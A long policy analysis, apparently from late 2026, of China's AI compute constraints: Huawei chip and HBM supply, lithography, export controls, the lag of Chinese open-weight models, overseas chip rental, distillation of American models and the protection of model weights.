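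Huawei has also brought forward the release of its next generation of chips. Cooter (2026), in *Huawei aims to deliver faster AI chips, faster*, reports that the Ascend 960DT will arrive in the first quarter of 2027, nine months ahead of schedule, and a second version in the third quarter, three months ahead. Two more generations are due in 2028 and 2029. Huawei has already shipped over 1,000 systems of linked AI chips to more than 370 customers, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026).

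Having the 960 design early does not make memory less scarce, however. Caijing's *华为全联接大会2026启幕* (2026), a Chinese report of the launch, gives figures for a system of 4,096 linked 960s. They imply that each chip does about twice as much arithmetic as a 950DT and carries about 250 gigabytes of HBM. The full version of the 950DT carries 144 gigabytes, and the version that Epoch expects Huawei to ship in 2026 carries 96. A gigabyte of HBM therefore supports roughly as much computing in the new chip as in the old one, so while memory is the limit, switching to the 960 early will not add much to the total computing power Huawei can produce.

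Huawei's prices also suggest that it is limited more by parts than by chip design. It recently raised the price of the 950DT by 60% and told customers that components were in short supply, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 of these chips in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, half of the 950DTs in Epoch's estimate for 2026.

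By 2028 the weakness of each chip will matter almost as much as the shortage of memory. Epoch splits the gap in output into two ratios, the amount of usable HBM that each company has and the amount of compute that it gets from each gigabyte. Considering only the chips that Huawei can make with Chinese HBM, the gap is

73 × 2.7 ≈ 200 in 2026, and

11 × 9 ≈ 100 in 2028.

Nvidia's advantage in memory shrinks to less than a sixth of what it was, because CXMT and XMC are expanding from almost nothing and wasting less of what they make. But Nvidia's new chips do far more arithmetic with similar amounts of memory, so its advantage in compute per gigabyte more than triples and the overall gap only halves.

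The ninefold figure is the least certain of the four. Epoch assumes that Nvidia's main chip in 2028 will have 256 gigabytes of memory, though reports have ranged from 192 to about 1,000. If Nvidia used more memory per chip, it would get fewer chips from the same supply and the gap would be smaller. Epoch still finds a gap of more than twentyfold at the extremes of its confidence intervals.

The difference in chip performance starts with lithography. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, and the TSMC process that Nvidia is moving to fits about 224 million. Without extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, Epoch expects SMIC to stay at 5–7 nm until at least the end of the decade, while TSMC moves to smaller sizes. Huawei must get most of its promised improvements from bigger dies or more dies per package, which Nvidia is also using. Nvidia's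 B200 arrived in late 2024, and the first Huawei AI chip to come close to it is due in late 2028.

Huawei's plan for the longer term is to stack one logic die on top of another, so that two layers of older transistors occupy the space of one. It calls this LogicFolding, and has begun with phone chips because they are small. If 70% of dies the size of Huawei's 137-square-millimetre phone chip work, the same density of defects would leave only about 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies working:

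0.70^(800/137) ≈ 0.12.

A stack needs two good dies, so about half of the phone-sized stacks would work but only 1–2% of the large ones, before counting bonding failures. Huawei does not plan to use LogicFolding in its AI chips until 2030. Nvidia expects to stack logic on a much finer process in 2028.

Epoch also tested what would happen if its assumptions were far too pessimistic. If Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese factories supplied, at a cost of over $40 billion, it could make about 11 million H100-equivalents, or 11% of Nvidia's output. If China's memory makers raised their HBM capacity eighteenfold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030, Huawei might make 12–18 million in 2030, or 12–18% of Nvidia's likely output in 2028.

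The 2030 numbers are best treated as a scenario, since they rest on guesses about a chip with no published specifications. But the conclusion about scale holds up well, because Huawei would still be far behind even if the numbers were off by a factor of two or three. That conclusion is weaker evidence of how good China's best model could be, because a training run on 100,000 H100-equivalents would need only about a ninth of Huawei's 2026 output.

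### The machines China already has

Export controls cannot remove the equipment already in SMIC's factories. The American Enterprise Institute estimates that Chinese companies bought close to 90 immersion DUV machines from ASML in 2024, adding to the several hundred DUV machines they already had. Each immersion machine can make at most about 2.4 million passes over a wafer a year. A 7 nm chip takes more than 80 lithography steps, and about a dozen of these need two to four exposures. That comes to roughly 100 passes per wafer, so 90 machines could process about two million wafers a year, somewhat fewer than the institute's estimate of several million.

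Huawei needs only a small fraction of that capacity. Epoch's estimate for 2026 includes about 1.07 million 950-series chips, each with two logic dies of around 400 square millimetres. About 140 of these dies fit on a wafer. If only 20% of them worked, Huawei would need 76,000 wafers, or about 4% of what the 90 machines could process in theory. In practice, machines stop for maintenance, a factory needs many other tools, and Chinese chipmakers use much of their equipment for simpler chips. But with so much spare capacity, lithography is unlikely to limit Huawei's production in 2026, which fits Epoch's finding that memory is the limit.

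Logic dies could be scarcer than Epoch assumes. Huawei's target for 2026 is 1.6 million logic dies, according to Epoch, enough for only 800,000 two-die chips. Epoch acknowledges that if logic or packaging runs short before memory, its estimates of what China could make with domestic memory become upper limits.

These machines help China to *sustain* its production, and even that requires some outside support. They need specialised maintenance about every six months, which ASML's engineers often do on site. The institute wants allied governments to ban this servicing, and a bill before Congress, the MATCH Act, would also forbid it. A ban would test China's resilience more severely than any control so far, because it would affect machines that already work. China's engineers may have learned to maintain the machines alone, but outsiders cannot tell while ASML still services them.

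*Rebuilding* would be much harder, since China can make very few replacement machines. Li (2026) reported in July, in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*, that China has started producing its own immersion DUV machines. James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, puts the planned output at five a year, compared with ASML's 130. At that rate, China would need eighteen years to replace the machines that Chinese companies bought in 2024.

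The production rate will presumably rise. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) uses ASML's history to project that China will make immersion machines at commercial scale in the mid-2030s. That is consistent with production starting in 2026, because a handful of machines a year is far below commercial scale.

### A Chinese EUV machine

A Chinese EUV machine would remove the limit on how advanced SMIC's process can get. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype early that year. Former ASML engineers built it with parts from older ASML machines and export-restricted components from the Japanese firms Nikon and Canon. The prototype produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. People who knew the project said the government wanted working chips by 2028, but that 2030 was more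 realistic.

The prototype is weak evidence that China can make EUV machines alone, because its builders learned their trade at ASML and its parts came partly from machines that ASML had sold. They most lacked optics as precise as those of Zeiss, ASML's German supplier, and second-hand dealers had not been able to provide them. The prototype does show that a country can get quite far with the outside support that controls fail to stop.

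In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, unveiled an EUV light source with what it says are 90% Chinese components. Its output is just 15 watts (Li 2026, *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*), and it is three to five years from mass production. Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, consulted South Korean specialists who doubt that China can develop a viable EUV machine within ten years. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, suspects that the announcements are meant partly to persuade Washington that the restrictions are pointless. Ahn recalls a similar stir a few years ago over a Chinese DUV machine, and has not heard of anyone using it in mass production.

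These dates differ partly because they refer to different achievements. A light source is one component of a machine. A prototype that prints a few working chips in 2030 would be a major engineering success but would not affect the supply of AI chips. ASML took eighteen years to go from its first prototype in 2001 to commercial chips in 2019. At the same pace, China would reach commercial chips in 2043, but copying is usually faster than inventing, and Low and colleagues use the late 2030s as the starting point for forecasting commercial-scale production.

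The difference between 2030 and 2038 hardly matters to Amodei's plan, but it could determine whether Belfield's slower Secure Chips Agreement ever has leverage over China.

### How Huawei recovered its phone chip

In 2019 the United States placed Huawei on its Entity List, which bars American firms from supplying a listed company without a licence. A year later it barred foreign foundries from using American technology to make Huawei's chips, and TSMC stopped supplying the company in September 2020. Huawei's phone business shrank sharply, but in August 2023 the company released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a 7 nm processor made by the Chinese foundry SMIC.

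Huawei took about three years to recover from losing access to TSMC. The recovery surprised many people in Washington, though perhaps it should not have, because SMIC had already sold 7 nm chips in 2022. TSMC had been making 7 nm chips in volume since 2018, so Huawei's new chip used a process about five years behind the best foundry, but it was good enough for an expensive phone.

However, although Huawei had lost a supplier, SMIC still had the imported DUV equipment it used to make the new processor. A Chinese foundry without that equipment could not have made it. The phone chip was also a poor guide to whether China could make AI chips, because a phone processor is small enough that a process with many defects still produces enough good ones. In 2025, two years after the Mate 60 Pro, Huawei was still using TSMC dies for its AI chips.

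Huawei's case is evidence against assuming that a blacklisted company will give up. The company had money, a protected home market and a government that wanted it to survive. Since being blacklisted, it has taken a role in every stage of Chinese chipmaking, from tools to finished products. Four people familiar with its operations told Reuters that staff on its chip teams often sleep at work.

### Do the controls speed up self-sufficiency?

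A common objection to chip export controls is that they speed up work on domestic chips and tools that China would otherwise have done slowly or not at all. *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, makes this case mainly through the behaviour of Chinese customers. For decades Beijing had pressed companies to buy Chinese chips and tools, but they resisted because the foreign ones were better. The controls made foreign supply risky, which gave these companies their own reason to switch. Their orders give Chinese suppliers revenue and equally useful feedback about what doesn't work.

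According to CSIS, Chinese firms held 10–15% of their home market for chipmaking equipment before the export controls. Their share rose to 25% in 2024 and 35% in 2025, and it is now 40% in etching and thin-film deposition. The research firm TrendForce expects domestic suppliers to have half of China's AI chip market in 2026.

A rising domestic share can mislead, though. Suppose Chinese firms make 20 chips and import 80, and controls then cut imports to 20. The domestic share rises from 20% to 50% even though domestic production hasn't changed. Part of the increase in the domestic share of AI chips must come from this effect, because the controls keep out Nvidia's best products. The equipment figures are more persuasive, since CSIS also reports that many American toolmakers were still selling more to China than before, though their sales grew less than they would have if Chinese customers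 had not been designing out their tools.

The reply is that China's drive to make its own chips predates the export controls. The state's chip programme dates from 2014 and 2015, and has received an estimated $150 billion of public money. On this view, Beijing had already decided to end its dependence, and selling it more chips would only have made the transition easier. When Washington recently allowed Nvidia to sell China its second-best AI chip, the H200, Beijing encouraged companies to avoid American chips unless absolutely necessary.

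But the programme's record before the controls was poor, as CSIS points out. It aimed for Chinese firms to supply 70% of the country's chips by the end of 2025, but they supplied about 30%. Funding and urging got factories built but didn't persuade customers to buy from them. China's response to the H200 is also ambiguous, because its government might not have objected to the imports if it had never faced the controls. CSIS quotes one explanation for the boycott that refers to escaping a chokehold after years of American sanctions.

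The two sides are partly arguing about different things. CSIS has good evidence that the controls increased demand for Chinese products. The dates of the chip programme show that the state's effort did not depend on the controls, although some of it may have been a response to earlier restrictions. The recruitment drive that brought ASML's engineers home began in 2019, the year Washington blacklisted Huawei and a year after it began pressing the Dutch to block EUV.

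Neither point shows that China will become self-sufficient *earlier*. The controls also deprive Chinese engineers of the machines and parts they need to learn, and people close to the EUV project told Reuters that the restrictions had slowed China's progress for years. Epoch AI concludes that the controls have made it harder, slower and more expensive for Huawei to compete.

Even if the controls bring self-sufficiency forward, they can still delay China's AI. A policy that brought Chinese EUV forward from 2040 to 2036 but halved the country's compute until 2030 would suit Amodei very well, but it would be bad for anyone who wanted leverage over China in the late 2030s.

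Comparing products that the controls cover with similar ones they don't could provide better evidence. If the controls are the cause, Chinese suppliers should gain ground fastest in the covered products, and soon after the relevant dates: October 2022 for the first equipment, September 2024 for the additional Dutch machines, and December 2024 for HBM. If the state's programme is the cause, they should gain at about the same pace in both groups. CXMT's orders for HBM equipment would be a good test. Orders placed well before December 2024 would suggest that it was going to enter the market anyway, while a surge afterwards would suggest that the controls prompted it to.

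Hybrid bonders, the machines that join stacked dies, offer an early hint because the controls do not cover them. China's share of sales at Besi, the leading Dutch maker, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the last quarter. Yet the Chinese toolmaker Naura unveiled its own hybrid bonder in March 2026, so Chinese industry was developing a substitute while still buying the foreign machine. This somewhat favors the reply to CSIS, but fear of a future ban would have the same effect. Ordinary products that no one expects to be banned would give a cleaner comparison.

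Loosening the controls would also test the argument. Epoch finds that Chinese AI companies still choose Nvidia hardware when they can get it, which suggests that many of Huawei's customers buy its chips for lack of an alternative. If Beijing let Chinese companies buy H200s freely and orders for Huawei's chips collapsed, the controls must have been creating much of the demand. If the orders held up, Huawei would have won those customers for good.

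## How much do rival developers rely on foreign chips and foreign models?

Chinese AI developers have far less compute than American ones, but their models trail by months rather than years. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai) combined.

The contrast also holds for individual models. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, took about 6.6 × 10²⁵, though that estimate is speculative. On Epoch's index of general ability, Kimi K2.5 scores 148 and GPT-5 scores 150. If both estimates are right, Moonshot almost matched GPT-5 less than six months later with about an eleventh of the training compute.

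Any developer who starts later saves some compute, because training methods improve and researchers publish many of them. For Amodei's plan, it matters how much of the remaining savings came from copying foreign models rather than from good engineering in Beijing, because a cut-off could stop the copying but not the engineering.

### How long is the lag?

Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models were an average of four months behind closed ones in early 2026. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the world's best model was not significantly better. It resampled the benchmark scores many times and treated the difference as not significant if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of the samples.

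That rule is generous because a model that is probably weaker can still pass. When Epoch required the open model to have a higher score, the lag rose to six months. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026. That was higher than GPT-5's score but lower than the 153.5 scored by Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had come out five months earlier.

The US government's testing centre for AI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found a longer lag. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the leading American models. Its method comes from school testing, and treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. The probability that model *i* solves task *j* is

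*p* = σ(*θᵢ* − *δⱼ*),

where *θᵢ* is the model's ability, *δⱼ* is the task's difficulty, and σ converts the difference into a number between 0 and 1. CAISI fitted the abilities and difficulties to results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to five fields. DeepSeek V4 came out at 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. Every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds were about twelve times as good.

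The choice of tests explains much of the difference between the four-month and eight-month estimates. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 was about two months behind. On SWE-bench Verified, a public test of software engineering, CAISI found V4 fairly close to GPT-5.5, at 74% against 81%. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another language, V4 scored 44% against GPT-5.5's 78%. A developer can tune a model to a public test or let the questions get into its training data, but it can't do either with a test it has never seen. Epoch AI warns that its four-month estimate may be too short because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks.

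CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, which makes cherry-picking less likely. But it is part of the US government, which is competing with China, and The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests it may have a political agenda. CAISI's chart shows the gap between American and Chinese models widening, but the article cites an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis on which the gap has held fairly steady. Tang Jie, the head of the Chinese developer Z.ai, has said the gap may be widening, and he has no obvious reason to overstate the American lead.

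Trends in the gap are harder to measure than its size on a given day. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn against using one set of benchmarks for all models, because each benchmark suits models from a particular era. The gap won't show up on an old test that every new model passes or a new test that every old model fails.

The lag also varies by skill. The British government's AI Security Institute tested models' hacking ability on 70 short tasks and on simulated networks. In July 2026, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from the short tasks. The seven-month figure comes mainly from a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert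 about 20 hours. By October the best open-weight model was Z.ai's GLM-5.3, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found it level with the best closed models from six to seven months earlier.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 performed unevenly against leading American models. When it came out in July, it beat the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI at building the visible parts of websites and apps, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. In 41 attempts to turn a known browser flaw into a working attack, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the strongest models did so about 20 times.

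Most of these figures compare open-weight models with closed ones, not China with the United States. The two comparisons now give similar results because the best open-weight models are Chinese, but Alibaba keeps some of its best models closed, and some American companies publish weights. On 3 December 2026, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Amazon's open-weight Ergo 177 days behind the best closed models and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind. A planner worried about terrorists needs to know the lag of open-weight models, whoever makes them, while Amodei's plan depends on the lag of Chinese models, including any that their developers haven't released.

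The table includes two other measurements. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses the length of task that a model can finish in half of its attempts, measured in human working time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a test of visual reasoning about photos of half-built furniture.

| Source | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, general index | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter rule |
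| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, five fields | About 8 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, hacking | 4–7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, length of task | About 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, furniture | About 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 and closed models, hacking | 6–7 months |
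| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models, general index | About 3 months |

This evidence is consistent with a Chinese lag of three to eight months, so the four-month and eight-month leads in the earlier calculations about pauses are reasonable as middle and upper estimates. The true lead may be longer than comparisons of public models can show, because American companies hold back some of their strongest models.

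### Smuggled, licensed and rented chips

Huawei and its Chinese competitors produce only about a twentieth as much computing power as Nvidia, so Chinese developers have good reason to use foreign chips. They can buy smuggled chips, buy the few types that Washington licenses for sale, or rent chips in other countries. A government can end some of these supplies much faster than others.

Smuggled chips are the hardest to take back. Once a server is running in a Chinese data centre, better border policing can only stop later shipments. Estimates of the total are poor because smuggling is hidden. *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), an opinion article, claims that $10 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips have reached Chinese companies and the Chinese military. At $40,000 per chip, including its share of the server, that would be 250,000 chips. Even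 if they were all older H100s, they would equal more than a quarter of Huawei's output for 2026. The $10 billion figure deserves caution, but even half that amount would matter.

Licensed sales, such as those of Nvidia's H200, need approval from both the US and Chinese governments. Either government could end these sales, but chips already delivered would keep working. The H200 does arithmetic as fast as an H100 and has more memory, so one H200 is worth more than one and a half average Huawei chips.

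Chinese developers can use Nvidia processors without importing them by renting them in data centres abroad, according to the Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). A developer in Beijing can send its data and code over the internet to a data centre in Malaysia, for example, and get back a trained model. The newspaper also mentions a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor. Nvidia chips overseas were reportedly crucial to the development of Kimi K3, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026), which cites The Information.

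Renting is the most fragile of these arrangements because the customer doesn't own the chips. If the provider stops serving Chinese companies, they could be left within a day with only the chips they have at home. A developer that rents most of its compute could therefore look strong until a cut-off and then lose more than one that had smuggled the same number of chips.

Nobody outside these companies knows how their compute divides between the three routes and domestic chips. This is a serious gap in the evidence, because the effect of cutting off overseas rental depends on how much of China's training compute it supplies. Losing a tenth would be a minor setback, but losing half would mean developers had to double their compute at home to replace it.

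### How distillation works

A developer that distils a stronger model first writes many prompts, such as programming problems. It sends these to the stronger model, called the teacher, and collects the answers, preferably with the reasoning that led to them. It filters out bad answers, for example by running the code to see if it works, and trains its own model, the student, on the rest.

The training makes the student more likely to write what the teacher wrote. If *x* is a prompt and *y₁*, *y₂*, … are the successive tokens (words or pieces of words) of the teacher's answer, the developer adjusts the student's weights to reduce

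−Σ log *p*(*yₜ* | *x*, *y₁*, …, *yₜ₋₁*),

where *p* is the probability that the student gives to each token after seeing the prompt and the earlier tokens. In the original form of distillation, the student learns from the probabilities that the teacher gave to every possible next token, which contain much more information. Companies that sell access to their models generally don't reveal these. Epoch AI calls the looser use of the word inaccurate, but it is now the usual one.

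A student model saves compute because the teacher model has already done the search for correct answers. If a model can solve a certain kind of problem only once in a thousand tries, it must generate about a thousand answers to get one worth training on. A good teacher supplies a correct answer almost every time, and it can also grade the student's answers or create new problems. This is why the teacher's reasoning is so valuable, and why American companies often hide it.

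Distillation doesn't take much data. Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens were enough to distil DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, into smaller models. A small model can learn a narrow skill from this little data, but it has no room for everything the larger model knows. R1 uses 37 billion parameters (the numbers in its weights) for each token it writes. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 94% on a test of competition mathematics, against R1's 97%, and 62% on a test of graduate-level science, against R1's 72%. One with 1.5 billion scored 84% in mathematics but only 34% in science, where guessing would have scored about 25%.

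Epoch thinks distillation could reduce the compute needed across many skills severalfold. One piece of evidence is Olmo 3, an open model that beat others of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so it accounts for at most a sixfold reduction in that case. Another piece of evidence is GPT-5 mini, which is probably a distilled version of GPT-5 with several times fewer parameters. People comparing the two preferred the full model only about 56% of the time, although the mini model does considerably worse on some tests.

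Epoch doubts that copying another model's answers cuts the compute needed by a factor of ten, the amount a Chinese developer would need to cancel its compute disadvantage. Copying answers doesn't replace the trial-and-error training behind the best reasoning models, so the developer must still build the practice environments and pay for much of that training itself. Epoch calls its evidence patchy. One of its examples is measured in training data and another in model size, and neither converts neatly into compute.

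### How much of the short lag does copying explain?

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude through over 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Epoch estimates that MiniMax may have got 100 billion tokens this way, 25 times what it took to distil R1. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by September Anthropic had tied more than 23 million exchanges to Moonshot alone, and that OpenAI had said users linked to Moonshot tried to extract its models' hidden reasoning.

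These numbers are good evidence that Chinese developers wanted the outputs of American models enough to go to some trouble for them, but weaker evidence of how much those outputs helped. Engineers at a Chinese company might use Claude to write software, as engineers elsewhere do, and in a count of exchanges this could look much like collecting training data. Even where the purpose is clear, nobody outside Moonshot can compare Kimi K3 with the model Moonshot would have built without Claude. Anthropic also campaigns for tighter export controls, so it has an interest in how much Chinese developers are thought to have benefited.

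The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* argues that Kimi K3's poor results at hacking support the accusations, because a copied model should be strong where the original model answers questions and weak where it refuses. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards before measuring their hacking skills, and ordinary customers, including distillers, can't do that. The results fit this explanation, but they would also fit a developer that had spent its limited compute on skills that sell, since more people will pay for a well-designed website than for a browser exploit.

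A rough calculation shows what Epoch's estimate would mean in months. Let *r* be the ratio of the leader's compute to the rival's, and *s* the saving from distillation. Let *k* be the yearly growth in the rival's effective compute, meaning the combined effect of more chips and better methods. The rival must grow by a factor of *r*/*s* to reach what the leader can do today, which takes

*T* = 12 × log(*r*/*s*) ÷ log *k* months.

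For illustration, the table uses assumed growth rates of ten times (*r* = 10) if the rival keeps adding chips and three times (*s* = 3) if it has to rely on better methods alone.

| Growth in effective compute | Time to catch up with distillation | Time to catch up without it |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold a year | 6 months | 12 months |
| Threefold a year | 13 months | 25 months |

The six-month lag in the first row is within the range of measured lags, so the assumptions are not absurd. From that starting point, ending distillation would delay the rival by six months, and ending its supply of new chips would delay it by seven. Doing both would delay it by 19 months, more than the sum of the two. In the earlier example with a six-month lead, Amodei's plan needed more than 12 months of extra delay, so on these figures only both measures together would be enough.

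The calculation probably overstates the effect of a cut-off. China makes its own chips, so its compute would keep growing. A developer that loses access to Claude keeps everything it has already learned from it, and can work out some of the leader's methods without seeing any outputs. But with fewer chips it could run fewer experiments, so its methods might improve more slowly. The result also depends heavily on *s*. If distillation saves only half of the compute, losing it delays the rival by less than four months when growth is tenfold.

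### The test that began in November 2026

Since 19 November, American rules have restricted the renting of chips abroad. According to KIberblick, a company needs an export licence to supply American chips to a data centre outside the United States if the data centre gives Chinese firms more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100s or 330 of the newer B200s. OpenAI and Anthropic have meanwhile made their models harder to distil.

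The limit is low for training a leading model. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and developers typically get perhaps 40% of that in a large training run. Training Kimi K2.5 on 750 of them would have taken

5.8 × 10²⁴ ÷ (750 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) ≈ 1.9 × 10⁷ seconds,

or about 220 days, and Kimi K3 presumably needed more. Four data centres at the limit could do the work in under two months if they could act as one, but training across distant sites is slow and awkward. Experiments take up most of a developer's compute and are much easier to spread around. A company willing to deal with dozens of small landlords could therefore keep much of its research going, provided that the authorities did not treat this as evasion.

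Moonshot has the most to lose because it trains its models on chips rented abroad. People familiar with the company told Reuters that it expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses overseas computing entirely. Kimi K4 would then arrive around mid-2027 instead of January. Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship. One source blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation and said the new rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

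If Moonshot's forecast is right and each release brings the same improvement as before, the company would progress at half its previous speed. It would be six months behind its previous pace after one year and twelve months behind after two. That would be a large effect, but it would build too slowly to offset an 18-month pause that started now. This estimate also assumes a complete cut-off, which the rule does not impose.

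Constantin, The Business Times and KIberblick all draw on the same Reuters story, whose sources are anonymous, so together they amount to little more than one piece of evidence. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* is a separate account of the same difficulties. Insiders may also have reasons to exaggerate, such as wanting Washington to relent or Beijing to send their company scarce Huawei chips.

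Statements from named companies are better evidence. EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) reports that Tencent said in November its next model would be late and development would slow. Alibaba expects its cloud business to grow more slowly for about a year and return to its previous pace in 2028. Both companies have shareholders who would object to being misled. If Alibaba is right, the controls will cause a delay rather than lasting damage, although cloud growth is only a rough guide to model progress.

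If Chinese customers are leaving overseas data centres, rents there should fall, which can be checked without relying on anyone's word. The Business Times reports that the hourly price of renting an Nvidia B300 fell from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 a few weeks later, and that Asian data centres have been sounding out American clients to replace Chinese ones. The 7% drop is small and could have other causes, but it is consistent with Chinese customers leaving.

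GLM-5.5's delay is poor evidence about the rule, which had been in force for only a week when Reuters reported the delay. It may also be weak evidence about distillation, because AI companies everywhere miss deadlines and a developer that quadruples the size of its model can expect trouble. GLM-5.5 has about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the model behind Z.ai's stopgap release, GLM-5.4.

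The chip rule and the distillation blocks arrived at nearly the same time, so it would be hard to tell from a slowdown across China which had caused it. Comparing companies might help. Moonshot depends on rented chips, while Z.ai has partly opened a data centre that runs on Chinese chips. If Moonshot falls back and Z.ai recovers, lost compute is the more likely cause. If both fall back equally, the distillation blocks become a more likely cause, though Z.ai's new data centre may be too small for a fair comparison.

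Moonshot is already looking for replacements, according to Constantin. It has begun to distil models from Google and Meta, is trying to rent more computing in Europe, and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. These attempts show that it needs some outside support, but also that it may be able to replace a supplier it loses. If Google and Meta tighten their safeguards too, Moonshot may turn to a model with published weights, which no company can stop it from distilling because anyone can download it.

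The lag on private tests is a better measure of Chinese developers' dependence than release dates alone. Moonshot could publish Kimi K4 six months late and still be only three months behind if it used the extra time well, or publish on time with a weaker model. The lag should be measured after a full generation of models has been trained under the new restrictions, which means the second half of 2027 at the earliest. Even then, it could mislead if the leaders slow down, because a delay like Anthropic's six-week one shortens the measured lag without making any Chinese company less dependent on foreign chips.

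## How much delay does keeping model weights secret buy?

A rival that steals a model's weights gets the model itself without paying to train it, while distillation gives it only an imperfect imitation. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a study of how to prevent such thefts, puts the reported cost of training OpenAI's GPT-4 at $78 million and the cost of running a leading model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

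Keeping model weights secret stops a rival from catching up cheaply by copying them, but it protects a lead only if the rival's other ways of getting an equally capable model are slow.

### Theft, imitation and independent development

Suppose that a developer finishes a new model today. A rival could steal the weights after *S* months, imitate the model from its outputs after *I* months, or develop an equal model independently after *R* months. It will have an equal model after

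min(*S*, *I*, *R*) months,

meaning the shortest of the three times. Better security increases *S* but not *I* or *R*, so it can never hold the rival back for longer than the shorter of those two. The table shows this with invented numbers, in months.

| Situation | Steal | Imitate | Develop | Rival has an equal model after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak security | 1 | 5 | 8 | 1 |
| Better security | 4 | 5 | 8 | 4 |
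| Near-perfect security | 24 | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| The same, with distillation made harder | 24 | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| The same, with chips denied as well | 24 | 12 | 20 | 12 |

The first improvement in security delays the rival by three months, because theft is still its quickest route. Making theft almost impossible adds only one more month, because the rival has imitated the model through distillation by month five. More security then adds no delay, but blocking distillation can hold the rival back until month eight, when it completes a model of its own. Delaying it beyond that requires slowing its own work, for example by denying it chips.

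Rivals cannot start imitating a model until they can use it, so keeping its weights secret delays them longer if the company also keeps the model to itself. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay on the security of AI companies, argues that the most capable and dangerous models are probably run internally, some without safeguards, and that companies should protect these first.

Keeping the weights secret does not protect the methods used to train them. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, Thiergart (2025) points out that an important algorithmic secret may be only a couple of lines of code. A rival that obtains it still has to train its own model, but *R* becomes shorter. RAND chose to study weights partly because they are easier to protect. A model's weights can fill terabytes, whereas an engineer can memorise its design.

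### What the highest security level demands

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry, and sorted attackers into five classes by skill and resources. The classes are (1) amateurs, (2) professionals looking for easy targets, (3) criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders, (4) ordinary operations by the most capable state agencies, and (5) those agencies' top-priority operations. Each class has a matching security level. A company at level 4 can probably stop most of the ordinary state operations. Level 5 is defined more cautiously, and a company at that level need only have a plausible claim that it could stop most of the top-priority ones.

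A company has to keep improving its security just to stay at the same security level, because AI is making attackers more capable. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites British government tests of AI models on a simulated attack against a company. Over eighteen months, the best public models went from almost no progress to completing more than half of the attack, at about £65 per attempt. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* calls for a national effort to reach the highest level, partly because of the threat from states and from less-resourced attackers who use AI.

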